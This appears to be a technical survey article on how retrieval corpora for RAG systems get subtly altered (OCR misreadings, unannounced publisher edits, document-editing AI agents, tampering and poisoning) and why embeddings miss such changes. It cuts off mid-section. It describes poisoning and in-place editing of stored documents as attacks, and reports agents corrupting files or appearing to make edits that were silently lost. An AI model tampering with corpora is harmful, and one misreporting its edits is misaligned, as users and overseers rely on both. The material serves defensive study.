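# Detecting subtle changes of meaning in the document collections that retrieval systems use

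## What is a retrieval corpus, and what counts as a subtle change to one?

A retrieval corpus is the collection of stored documents that a search or question-answering system draws on, such as a hospital's drug protocols or a company's contracts. Many such systems now fetch a few passages that seem relevant to a question and have a language model write an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, credit it to a team at Facebook AI Research in 2020. It appeals to operators because they can make the system cover something new by replacing a file, without changing the model.

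Anyone who alters a document, by mistake or on purpose, also alters the answers that depend on it. A subtle change alters what a reader would learn from the text but leaves almost all of its words the same. For example, a dose might go from 5 to 50, or a "not" might drop out. Such changes are much harder to spot than a page of garbled text, because the wording and the usual numerical representation of the text hardly change.

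### From source file to answer

Suppose a hospital adds a PDF of dosing rules. A parser extracts the plain text, and another program cuts it into chunks, which are passages, often a few hundred words long, that the system will embed and retrieve as single units. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called a vector. The system stores the vector with the chunk's text and metadata such as page number and timestamp, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. When someone later asks a question, the system embeds it with the same model, finds the k chunks whose vectors are closest, and puts their text into the prompt. Many systems also run a keyword search, a combination Mu and colleagues now regard as mainstream, and use another model to re-rank the candidates. The vectors affect only which chunks reach the prompt, and the language model works from the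 text of those chunks.

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The system retrieves one chunk that gives 2023 revenue as $8 million and another that gives 2024 revenue as $10 million, and it answers 25%. If the 2023 figure were changed to $9 million, the same system, working just as well, would answer 11%. Faithfulness, a common quality measure, is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved chunks support. It is 1.0 for both answers, so checking answers against chunks cannot expose a corrupted chunk.

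The document can change at four points along this path. The obvious one is the source file. An edit there reaches every later stage the next time the system indexes the file.

The parsed text can go wrong while the source stays intact. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 parsing models on 1,475 pages whose correct text the researchers knew exactly, each page in a clean, a digitally degraded and a photographed or recaptured version. The best model averaged 79.69 points out of 100. Some of its errors are just the kind that nobody notices. GLM-OCR turned a shipping total of USD 426,370.00 into USD 420,370.00 while copying the amount in words correctly, and that was on a clean page. HunyuanOCR lost a $3,845.00 total from a medical bill. Gemini-3.1-Pro read revenue growth of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit page, having got the other two versions of that page right. (Recognition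 errors do lower the quality of retrieval and answers, as *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) measured.)

Someone with write access to the database can also alter a stored chunk without touching the file it came from. Chunks usually overlap. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 400 shared between neighbours, so most sentences appear in two chunks. An edit to the source changes both, but an edit to a single stored chunk leaves the old wording in its neighbour, so the corpus then contains two conflicting versions of the same sentence.

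Last, the stored vector can stop matching its text. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) notes that when a document changes, a typical system has to regenerate the embedding as a separate step; in its benchmark, the vector lagged by 3.54 milliseconds on average. That lag is small, but *LiveVectorLake* (2026) notes that production systems often refresh their indexes only hourly or daily, and until the next refresh the index still describes the old version of the document. A wrong vector can change an answer even when the corpus text is intact, because the system no longer retrieves the right chunk.

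### When an edit changes the meaning

Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in *Making Revisions Understandable*, define an edit as a single insertion, deletion or substitution that leaves well-formed text both before and after. One of their examples is adding "in 1949" to "She died from an illness". They note that studies of student writing from around 1980 already divided edits into meaning-preserving and meaning-changing ones. But the schemes they survey sort edits by the editor's intention, which isn't quite what a monitor (a person or program watching the corpus) needs. The typical scheme they describe counts simplification as meaning-changing, yet cutting a redundant phrase may leave every claim unchanged. A copy-editor who replaces "must" with "should" to soften the tone, meanwhile, has changed a rule without intending to.

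A test based on claims avoids this. An edit changes meaning if some claim gains or loses the text's support. A harmless edit alters wording or format and leaves the support for every claim as it was. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, sorted Wikipedia revisions in nearly this way. They count an update of Prius sales from 4.7 to 5.264 million as factual because the old text supports the claim that the Prius sold fewer than 5 million units and the new text refutes it. They don't count replacing "stringent" with "drastic", or listing deaths before recoveries instead of after. Their formula covers only claims that the old text supported or refuted, but their prose also counts newly added facts, so the definition above includes claims that gain support.

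This requires judgement. A reader could argue that "drastic" is slightly stronger than "stringent", and for a legal text they might be right.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "Do not give the drug to patients with kidney failure" supports "kidney failure rules out the drug", contradicts "patients with kidney failure may have the drug", and leaves open whether patients with liver failure may have it.

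### One passage, six edits and a paraphrase

The following dosing instruction is invented, and so are both drugs in it:

> Adults with normal blood pressure must take 5 mg of quorbine once daily, two hours before zelphate. Do not give quorbine to patients with kidney failure.

A harmless paraphrase, also invented, would be:

> Never administer quorbine in renal failure. Every normotensive adult has to take one 5 mg dose each day, 120 minutes ahead of zelphate.

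The table compares this paraphrase with one edit of each kind. Its last column gives the lexical overlap with the original, measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. The original has 24 distinct words, so changing "5" to "50" leaves 23 shared words out of 25, an index of 0.92.

| Kind of edit | Change | A claim whose status changes | Overlap |
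|---|---|---|---|
| Number or unit | "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | "The daily dose is 5 mg": supported, then contradicted | 0.92 |
| Negation | "Do not give" becomes "Give" | "Patients with kidney failure may have quorbine": contradicted, then supported | 0.92 |
| Strength of obligation | "must" becomes "should" | "The dose is compulsory": supported, then open | 0.92 |
| Entity | "kidney" becomes "liver" | "Kidney failure rules out quorbine": supported, then open | 0.92 |
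| Order or role | "quorbine" and "zelphate" trade places in the first sentence | "Quorbine comes before zelphate": supported, then contradicted | 1.00 |
| Deleted condition | "with normal blood pressure" disappears | "Adults with high blood pressure must take quorbine": open, then supported | 0.88 |
| Harmless paraphrase | both sentences, reworded | none | 0.21 |

These kinds come from several test sets, none of which covers all six. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) covers changed quantities and units, "must" weakened to "should", negation and deleted constraints, in short software and clinical instructions. *ALEE* (2026) covers the role swap, exchanging who did what to whom while keeping nearly all the words. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) adds a related change, in which a modifier attaches to the wrong noun. The best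 source for entities is *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o to plant a single word-level error in each of 646 medical answers. Of these errors, 54% altered an entity or term and 30% a number or dose; negations, such as "with" head injuries turned into "without", were rarer. Because one language model generated these errors on request, their shares are a poor guide to what goes wrong in a real hospital's files.

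In the overlap column, harmful edits tend to score higher than faithful rewrites, so the amount of text changed is a poor way to catch bad edits. Frias measured the same pattern on a larger scale. Reversals of an instruction had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful full rewrites, because reversing an instruction takes only a word or two. Some harmless edits are just as small, however, and correcting a comma leaves the overlap at 1.00, the same as swapping the drugs.

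### Measuring similarity and scoring a detector

An embedding is usually a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, an older tool that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, used 256 per chunk by default. The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

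The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The inverse cosine converts this to an angle of about 16 degrees. By coincidence, Frias reports nearly the same cosine, 0.9608, for a real pair of clinical instructions, one beginning "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug". If both vectors have length 1, as they do in many systems, the straight-line distance between their tips is √(2(1 − cos θ)), or 0.28 for the clinical pair, on a scale that runs to 2. Some tools report 1 − cos θ instead and label it distance or drift.

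Cosines close to 1 need some care. A value of 0.99 still means an angle of 8 degrees, and 0.999 means 2.6.

Cosine similarity and lexical overlap can rank sentences in opposite orders, which is why embeddings are useful for search. OpenAI compares the question "When did we go to the moon?" with two sentences. One dates the first lunar landing to July 1969, and has a word overlap of 0% with the question (the count evidently ignores "the") and a cosine similarity of 0.65. The other is about eating a moon cake, and has an overlap of 40% and a cosine similarity of 0.28.

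A detector uses such measurements to give each case a suspicion score, and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cut-off that an operator chooses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, so 20 alarms on 1,000 harmless revisions is a rate of 2%. Even a low rate can create a lot of work, since a 1% rate on 100,000 harmless revisions produces 1,000 false alarms for somebody to read.

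Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a detector without fixing a cut-off. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that in medicine, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. For a corpus, it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad edit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two bad edits score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the bad edit scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Scoring edits at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

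When the suspicion score for the dosing passage is one minus the Jaccard index, all six bad edits score between 0 and 0.13 and the paraphrase scores 0.79. The paraphrase outscores every bad edit, so the AUROC is 0. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, treat a value below 0.5 as a sign that the analyst has the direction of the test backwards, and the remedy is to reverse it. That would be a bad remedy here, because the detector would then flag light edits and pass thorough rewrites, including one that also changed the dose.

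### Three questions for a monitor

Asking whether a document is still all right can mean asking at least three things: whether the text has changed, whether the meaning has changed, and whether the text is now false. The answers can easily differ. The harmless paraphrase changes the text but keeps the meaning. The Prius update changed the meaning and presumably made the article more accurate. A dosing rule that nobody has edited for three years may be false because the guidance has changed.

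Detecting a change requires a trusted copy (an earlier version known to be correct) or a record of one. A short fingerprint of the old file is enough, because the check only has to show whether the current file differs from it.

Detecting a change in meaning also requires comparing two versions, but here the monitor needs the old text itself. Given only "Adults must take 5 mg of quorbine", nobody can tell that a condition about blood pressure was removed. In Schuster and colleagues' task of flagging factual revisions, the input always includes the sentence before and after the revision.

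Judging whether a text is false requires correct evidence from another source, but not an earlier version of the text. When Kwok and colleagues gave a strong language model the correct supporting passage, it scored 91% at distinguishing true medical answers from ones with a planted error (the score is macro F1, an average over the two classes). With a wrong passage, it scored about 35%, worse than with no passage. Biomedically trained annotators working from search results reached 53.3%. A monitor that looks for evidence in the corpus it is checking has this problem, because somebody may have changed the passage it relies on.

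A trusted copy is not always available. According to *LiveVectorLake*, existing vector databases let operators update entries but keep no version history, so once a new chunk overwrites the old one, the old wording survives only if the operator saved it elsewhere.

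## Where do such changes come from, and how much harm do they do?

Many of the well-documented cases start with the software that turns scanned pages into text. Others start with a publisher who rewords a file, or with an AI agent that damages a document while doing what someone asked. Few of the cases involve an attacker.

### Misread pages

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. Traditional OCR programs work more or less character by character, and their mistakes are often easy to recognize. Many operators now use vision-language models instead, which are language models that also accept images. These tend to make fewer errors, but their output is fluent even where it is wrong.

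*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured this by garbling about 5% of the characters on 1,455 single pages and having 15 systems transcribe them. When the letters of an English word were out of order, traditional programs never restored the original word. Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for OCR, restored 59%. Gemini-3-Flash restored none, so not every vision-language model has the problem. Reading "prbolem" as "problem" is harmless in itself, but a model that replaces unlikely words with likelier ones may also replace a rare drug name. The garbling also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on untouched words to 7.3 times its normal level.

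Real archives have this problem too. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested OCR systems on 175 scanned pages, mostly typewritten, from Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best vision-language model got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional program. But the vision-language models also substituted plausible words that changed the meaning. Names and dates were especially at risk because the surrounding text gives few clues to them. One wrong digit on a page of 2,000 characters adds only 0.05 percentage points to the character error rate, so an operator who chooses a parser by that rate will hardly notice the error. The paper's analysis of these substitutions is qualitative, so how often they occur is unclear.

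A parser can get every character right and still change the meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract that requires delivery within 60 days and sets a penalty of $2,000 a day. The earlier terms, 90 days and $5,000, are struck through. The parser kept the words but dropped the lines through them, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model's answer, based on this text, attributed the problem to drafting errors in the contract.

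On documents where colour, underlining or strikethrough carries meaning, OCR accuracy in these tests averaged 82.9%, but only about 53% of answers were correct. With one parser, PaddleOCR-VL, the system retrieved 11 percentage points less of the needed evidence than with a perfect transcription, while answer accuracy was 41 points lower. So the system still mostly found the right passages, and the damage came from errors in the transcribed passages. OCR accuracy was slightly lower on watermarked pages, at 80.5%, yet 90.2% of answers were correct, presumably because the language model could work around scattered errors.

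*OCR Hinders RAG* gives an earlier estimate of the overall harm. With the best parser it tested, the answer score fell from 36.1 to 31.1, a loss of 14%, and severe recognition errors cut the performance of most retrievers and language models nearly in half. The benchmark is a poor guide to subtle errors because its noise scale counts a question as affected only if the match between the evidence and the parsed text is 0.95 or below. One wrong digit in a passage of a hundred characters leaves a match of 0.99, so the question doesn't count as affected.

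### Unannounced changes at the publisher

A corpus that copies public documents will also copy any changes their publishers later make. On March 5, 2025, someone renamed a column in a US Department of Veterans Affairs dataset from "gender" to "sex" and changed the dataset's title and description to match. The dataset, which covers veterans' use of health care in 2021, had not changed since its publication in 2022. Its change log was still empty on May 1. Freilich and Kesselheim reported the case in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (*The Lancet*, 2025) as part of an audit of federal health data.

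Mather (2025), in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, reproduced the main counts. Of 232 datasets, 114 had substantial alterations, and in 106 of those "gender" had been replaced with "sex". The change was logged or otherwise indicated in only 15 of the 114. The edit affected a column header or another data classification in 89 of the 114, and tags or descriptive text in the other 25.

The researchers could find these edits because the Internet Archive had kept older copies. They compared old and new versions with Microsoft Word's comparison tool (The Journalist's Resource, *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*). They compared only words, and Euronews (2025) noted that it was unclear whether anyone had altered the numbers too. Since many datasets had no archived copy, the 49% may not hold for federal data in general. The agencies gave no explanation,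 but the timing fits a presidential directive of January 20, 2025 on the use of the two words.

Many of these edits change the meaning of the text, judged by which claims it supports. A survey that asked people for their gender does not directly support a claim about their sex, and some people would answer the two questions differently. The question in one dataset changed from "Are PTSD clinical trials gender diverse?" to "Do PTSD clinical trials include men and women?", and the two could have different answers for the same trials. But some of the edits may have been corrections. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the publisher had previously used both words for the same data, so the new wording was more consistent.

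### AI agents that edit documents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by opening and rewriting files. If those files belong to a retrieval corpus, the agent's mistakes become part of what the retrieval system returns.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, the largest test of such mistakes. It is built from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each editing task is paired with one that reverses it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category and then, in a separate session, merge the files back in date order. If it made no mistakes, the result should match the original. A program written for each field compares the content of the two versions. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't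 lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

The researchers put 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, finished with similarity scores of 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. This is the drop in the similarity score, not the share of words that were wrong. Across all 19 models, the average loss was 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

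About 80% of the total damage came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten points. Such a loss had occurred in 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs after two interactions and in 38.1% after 20, so if an agent's first few edits are clean, that is weak evidence that later ones will be too. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice because the document keeps its length and shape.

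GPT-5.4's final score was lower on longer documents, at 91.4% for 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for 10,000. With tools for reading files and running code, it scored 68.3%, about three points lower than without them, though this set-up was basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that production systems can add verification steps. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34%, and for Python at under 1%.

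These figures are probably out of date as well. The paper appeared in April 2026, developers have released stronger models since, and no DELEGATE-52 scores for them seem to be public. Scores had been rising quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, two models 16 months apart. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark, covers one newer model, GPT-5.5. It gave agents 210 tasks on Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and checked both the requested edit and the parts that should have stayed the same. GPT-5.5 passed 67.1% in its best set-up, barely more than GPT-5.4's 66.2%. The main kinds of failure included broken formulas and tables flattened into plain text. A failed task doesn't always mean a corrupted file, so this pass rate can't be used as a substitute for a DELEGATE-52 score.

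An agent may also fail to make a change it appears to have made. A Word document is a compressed bundle of XML files, and *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpacked the bundle, edited the XML directly and repacked it. The edit could look correct in the XML, but Word might still reject the file or silently discard the change. If the lost change was a corrected dose, the old dose stays in the corpus while people believe the agent has replaced it.

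### Editing a document and inserting one

It is hard to find public accounts of someone tampering with a document in a live RAG system, or carelessly corrupting one by hand. This is only weak evidence that such changes are rare, because a database without version history would keep little trace of them.

Research on deliberate corruption mostly studies adding new documents rather than changing existing ones. In their survey, Mu and colleagues found that data poisoning, which they describe as injecting malicious text into the knowledge base, is the largest topic in the RAG security literature, making up 28.4% of it. The injected text must resemble the target question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must mislead the language model once it is in the prompt.

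Someone who edits an existing document needs to do little to make sure the system retrieves it. A hospital's dosing rule, for example, already comes up when a nurse asks about the dose, and it will still come up after "5 mg" is changed to "50 mg". The document also keeps its title, its place in the collection and its reputation, which leaves much less evidence for filters that look for signs of an inserted document. The edit also replaces the correct text, which an inserted document would have to compete with. However, the editor needs write access to the file, the database or some step in between, whereas an outsider may be able to insert a document just by publishing a page that the system collects.

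### What false text does to answers

The RAGStress benchmark (Yang, Ma and Du, *RAGSTRESS*, October 2026) measures how much answers deteriorate when the stored text is wrong. It starts from the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A language model turned each question into a short reference article that names the correct option, then produced 12 corrupted versions of the article, making 182,546 documents in total. Five models answered 700 of the questions, with five retrieved articles for each question. A filter restricted each search to one kind of document, so in the corrupted conditions the models never received a clean article.

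The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for the three kinds of corruption are averages over versions that the researchers call subtle, moderate and obvious.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean articles | Wrong option named as correct | Contradiction added | Numeric typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 |
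| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 |

Every model is at least 98.6% accurate with clean articles, so a test on a clean corpus can't show which system will cope with a corrupted one. When the article names a wrong option, which the researchers call factual corruption, accuracy falls to between 25% and 76%, depending on the model and version, and all five models do worse than they would with no articles. Knowing more doesn't reliably protect a model. Qwen3-32B beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points without retrieval but trails it by 45 points with false articles.

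Subtle factual corruption does about as much harm as the obvious kind, with a difference of at most four points. A corruption is subtle here if the false option is easy to confuse with the true one, and obvious if the false option is clearly inferior. Both kinds replace one option with another, so they alter a similar amount of text. The models followed implausible answers about as readily as plausible ones, but there was no direct comparison between a one-character edit and a rewritten paragraph. The severity levels come from a language model's instructions, and no human readers checked them.

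Numeric typos look almost harmless mostly because of how answers are scored. A typo drops, adds or swaps digits but leaves the letter of the correct option in place. If option B is "5 mg" and the corrupted article gives the correct answer as "B) 50 mg", a model that answers B still gets the point. But a nurse who asked the same system for the dose, without any options, could be told 50 mg. Many exam answers also contain no numbers, which would further reduce the measured effect. The scores of 88.6 to 96.2% therefore don't show that wrong numbers are safe.

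Yang and colleagues also ran the search over the whole collection, with clean and corrupted articles together. About 79% of the retrieved articles were corrupted versions, yet the models still answered 74.7 to 95.0% of the questions correctly. This is limited evidence of robustness, because half of the corrupted versions contain only numeric typos or irrelevant padding and still name the right option. The result suggests that correct text elsewhere in the corpus can reduce the effect of a bad document, but it doesn't show how much contamination a system can tolerate.

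### Counting the edits that took effect

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested edits much closer to those in the dosing example. A program swapped names or places, changed numbers, or inserted negations in retrieved passages just before the language model received them. The original passages came mainly from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset. Because the edits were made after retrieval, the results measure only how the model handles altered text. The system retrieved three passages per question, and the table groups the runs by how many of those passages the program actually changed.

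| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | 95% interval | Runs that repeated a planted value | Runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0–1.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 25.0–47.6% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 40.1–66.5% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 51.5–92.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

A lost answer is one that was correct with the original passages but not after the edit. Lost answers aren't always false statements, because the model often replied that it lacked enough information. Such refusals don't show that the model had rejected the false text, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value also declined to commit.

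Substituted names and numbers each reappeared in the model's answers in 15.2% of runs, while inserted negations reappeared in only 1.1%. The 15.2% figure understates the risk because it includes runs in which the program changed nothing. With two altered passages, the model repeated substituted names in 38% of runs and substituted numbers in 32%. The 1.1% figure is a lower bound because the automatic check looked for an explicit negative word and could miss an answer that had simply changed from yes to no.

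An earlier version of the study ranked the three kinds of edit, with name swaps doing the most damage and negations the least. Fasolino withdrew the ranking after he began to record which edits had taken effect. His program could only change a number if the passage contained a suitable one, and most didn't. When he requested edits to all three passages, number changes reached all three in 6% of cases, name swaps in 29% and negations in 37%. The earlier version had therefore compared the edits at different levels of corruption. It also had no true baseline, because a rounding rule always put one corrupted passage in the condition that was supposed to be clean. In the new runs, the system lost 40.1% of its correct answers to name swaps, 37.4% to number changes and 26.6% to negations, but these figures are too uncertain to rank the three.

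The same worry applies to other tests, including tests of detectors. If some of the planted edits were never made, a detector that correctly flags nothing in those cases will appear to have missed them. The quality filter that Yang and colleagues describe checks the format of each corrupted article, which wouldn't reveal an edit that failed to change the answer.

Fasolino's percentages come from 37 distinct questions put to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They clearly rise as the number of altered passages goes from zero to three, but the exact rates shouldn't be applied to other systems. The instructions also affected the results. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the model refused in all 147 runs in which it received three true but irrelevant ones. When it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered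 correctly 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% with the clean passages.

Both experiments use facts that were probably in the models' training data, so a model has some chance of detecting an error. It would have no such chance with a hospital's private dosing rule, so an error there could well do more harm, but neither experiment measured this.

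## Why do small edits barely move an embedding?

An embedding has the same length however long the chunk is, so the model has to combine perhaps several hundred tokens, and each one has only a small effect on the result. Training also determines which differences change the embedding, and most training examples reward the model for getting the topic right. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" alters only a token or two and leaves the topic the same, so the embedding barely changes.

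### Averaging tokens into one vector

An embedding model usually computes a vector for every token, then turns these vectors into one in a step called pooling. Mean pooling, a common method, averages them, though some models instead use the vector of a special token at the start or end of the text.

If a chunk has n tokens with vectors x₁ to xₙ, the pooled vector is

$$p = \frac{1}{n}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)$$

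Suppose an edit changes m of the tokens and shifts the vector of each by the same amount, d. The other terms of the sum stay as they were, so the new pooled vector is

$$p' = p + \frac{m}{n}\,d$$

How far this turns the vector depends on the direction of d. If d points the same way as p, only the length changes and the cosine similarity stays at exactly 1. A shift at right angles to p turns the vector about as far as a shift of that size can. If d is also as long as p, the tangent of the angle is m/n, and

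$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (m/n)^2}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2$$

Changing one token in 200 moves the vector by 0.005 of its length, turns it by about 0.3 degrees, and lowers its cosine with the original vector from 1 by about 0.0000125. The drop in cosine grows with the square of the movement, so doubling the length of the chunk halves the movement but cuts the drop to a quarter. Ten changed tokens lower the cosine by a hundred times as much as one does if they all shift the vector the same way, but only about ten times as much if their shifts point in unrelated directions.

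### How real models depart from the average

The formula is a simplification, because embedding models use attention, a mechanism that makes each token's vector depend on the other tokens too. Inserting a "not" therefore also shifts the vectors of the words around it.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports the cosine between "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its negation for nine models. The sentence has seven words, so an added "not" is about one token in eight, and the formula predicts a drop in cosine of 0.008. The models gave cosines of 0.93 to 0.97, a drop of 0.03 to 0.07, which is roughly four to nine times the prediction. But even if the formula's prediction were ten times too low for a 200-token chunk, the cosine after a one-token edit would still be about 0.9999.

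A document's embedding is roughly an average of the embeddings of its sentences. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) tested how well a weighted sum of sentence embeddings could reproduce each document's embedding. The best weights accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average, ranging from 75 to 99% across models and datasets. The test somewhat favors averaging, because the weights were fitted to each document separately.

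However, earlier sentences tended to get more weight. The researchers also inserted meaningless placeholder text amounting to 20% of a document. Plain averaging predicts a cosine of about 0.98 wherever the text is inserted. In models that give each position its own fixed vector, the cosine fell to 0.885 after an insertion at the start and 0.963 after one at the end. In models with rotary encoding, another way to represent position, it fell to 0.819 and 0.968. In models that use a third method, ALiBi, it fell only to 0.981 and 0.999.

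Deletions had less effect than insertions. Removing half of a document's sentences from the middle left a median similarity of 95%.

The bias toward the beginning of a text persisted when Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so writers' habit of putting important things first doesn't fully explain it. They suspect that it arises because developers truncate overlong training texts at the end, so models train more on beginnings. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar bias in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, the embedding of a whole text had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with that of its opening part, 0.75 with the middle and 0.73 with the end.

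This bias seems to be a minor problem for search. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports that placing a target sentence at the end of a 512-token chunk lowered the chunk's rank by one place on average and left the median rank unchanged. The bias probably makes it harder for a monitor that compares vectors to detect an altered dose in the last sentence of a chunk than in the first, though nobody seems to have tested this with one-word edits.

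### Length and variety

It also seems that no one has directly measured the effect of one edit in chunks of increasing length. The closest test used passages of a single typical length. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert, 2026) took 500 excerpts from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*, averaging 46 words, and replaced one word in each with either a synonym or a random word. For example, "good relations" became "right relations" in one version and "than relations" in the other. The paper then compared each version with the original, using the averaged token vectors of a GPT-style model.

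Synonyms scored almost the same as the other replacement words, though they would score clearly higher if the cosine tracked meaning. Turning one set of scores into the other would take an average shift of 0.00006. The two scores for the same excerpt had a correlation of 0.94, so the cosine depended mostly on the excerpt and the position of the word, and hardly at all on whether the new word made sense. The dilution formula gives a total drop of only about 0.0002 when one token in 46 changes, which leaves little room for a larger gap between the two sets.

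Embeddings do reflect larger changes. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark that inserts or removes at least 15% of a document, measures how closely the drop in similarity matches the size of the change, where 1 is a perfect score. On removals, text-embedding-3-large scores 0.81 to 0.88, about the same as word overlap. On insertions, it scores 0.74 to 0.78, while word overlap scores 0.94 to 0.97. The insertion test slightly favors word overlap, because the benchmark's formula for the ideal similarity is almost exactly what word overlap computes when all the inserted words are new.

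Long texts also tend to have similar embeddings even when they are unrelated. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compared random pairs of comments using DeBERTa, a general language model. The average cosine was 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120. So with this model, a cosine of 0.97 between the old and new versions of a chunk is no higher than the average for two unrelated long comments. The baseline varies widely between models. Across all lengths, random pairs averaged 0.924 with DeBERTa, compared with 0.520 for BGE and 0.111 for mpnet, two models built for comparing sentences.

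Length is only part of the reason why embeddings crowd together. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, considered a text vector that is the plain average of k sentence vectors of length 1. They proved that the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the text and its sentences is

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

where C is the average distance between pairs of sentences. For ten sentences with C = 0.4, this gives 0.2, so the average sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with the chunk that contains it. If all ten said the same thing, the cosine would be 1. The researchers then tested a real model on scientific abstracts. Joining ten unrelated sentences squeezed the embeddings together about three times as much as repeating one sentence ten times.

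This kind of dilution makes it harder to retrieve the right chunk for a question about one sentence, but variety in a chunk doesn't necessarily make an edit harder to detect. Under plain averaging, the vectors of varied sentences partly cancel out, so the pooled vector is shorter (0.8 instead of 1 in the example) and the same shift turns it slightly further.

### What training rewards

Developers usually train embedding models by contrastive learning, using pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training raises the cosine similarity between the two texts in a pair and lowers their similarity to other texts. Those other texts are mostly about something else, so a model can do well by matching topics. It learns little about distinguishing "take 5 mg" from "take 50 mg", because the two rarely appear as a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

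Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* that contrastive training pushes texts with different content apart, but a statement and its negation have nearly the same content. Popular training datasets also contain too little negation. This scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because large language models trained on huge web crawls have similar trouble with negation.

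The best evidence that training data matters comes from *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023). Chiang, Chuang and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit comments and made six altered versions of each, changing at most one content word or adding or removing a "not". They ran 60 models on the resulting 6,000 pairs. The table compares two versions of one small model, MiniLM-L6, that were trained on different data. It shows average cosines, adjusted for how similar random sentences are in each model.

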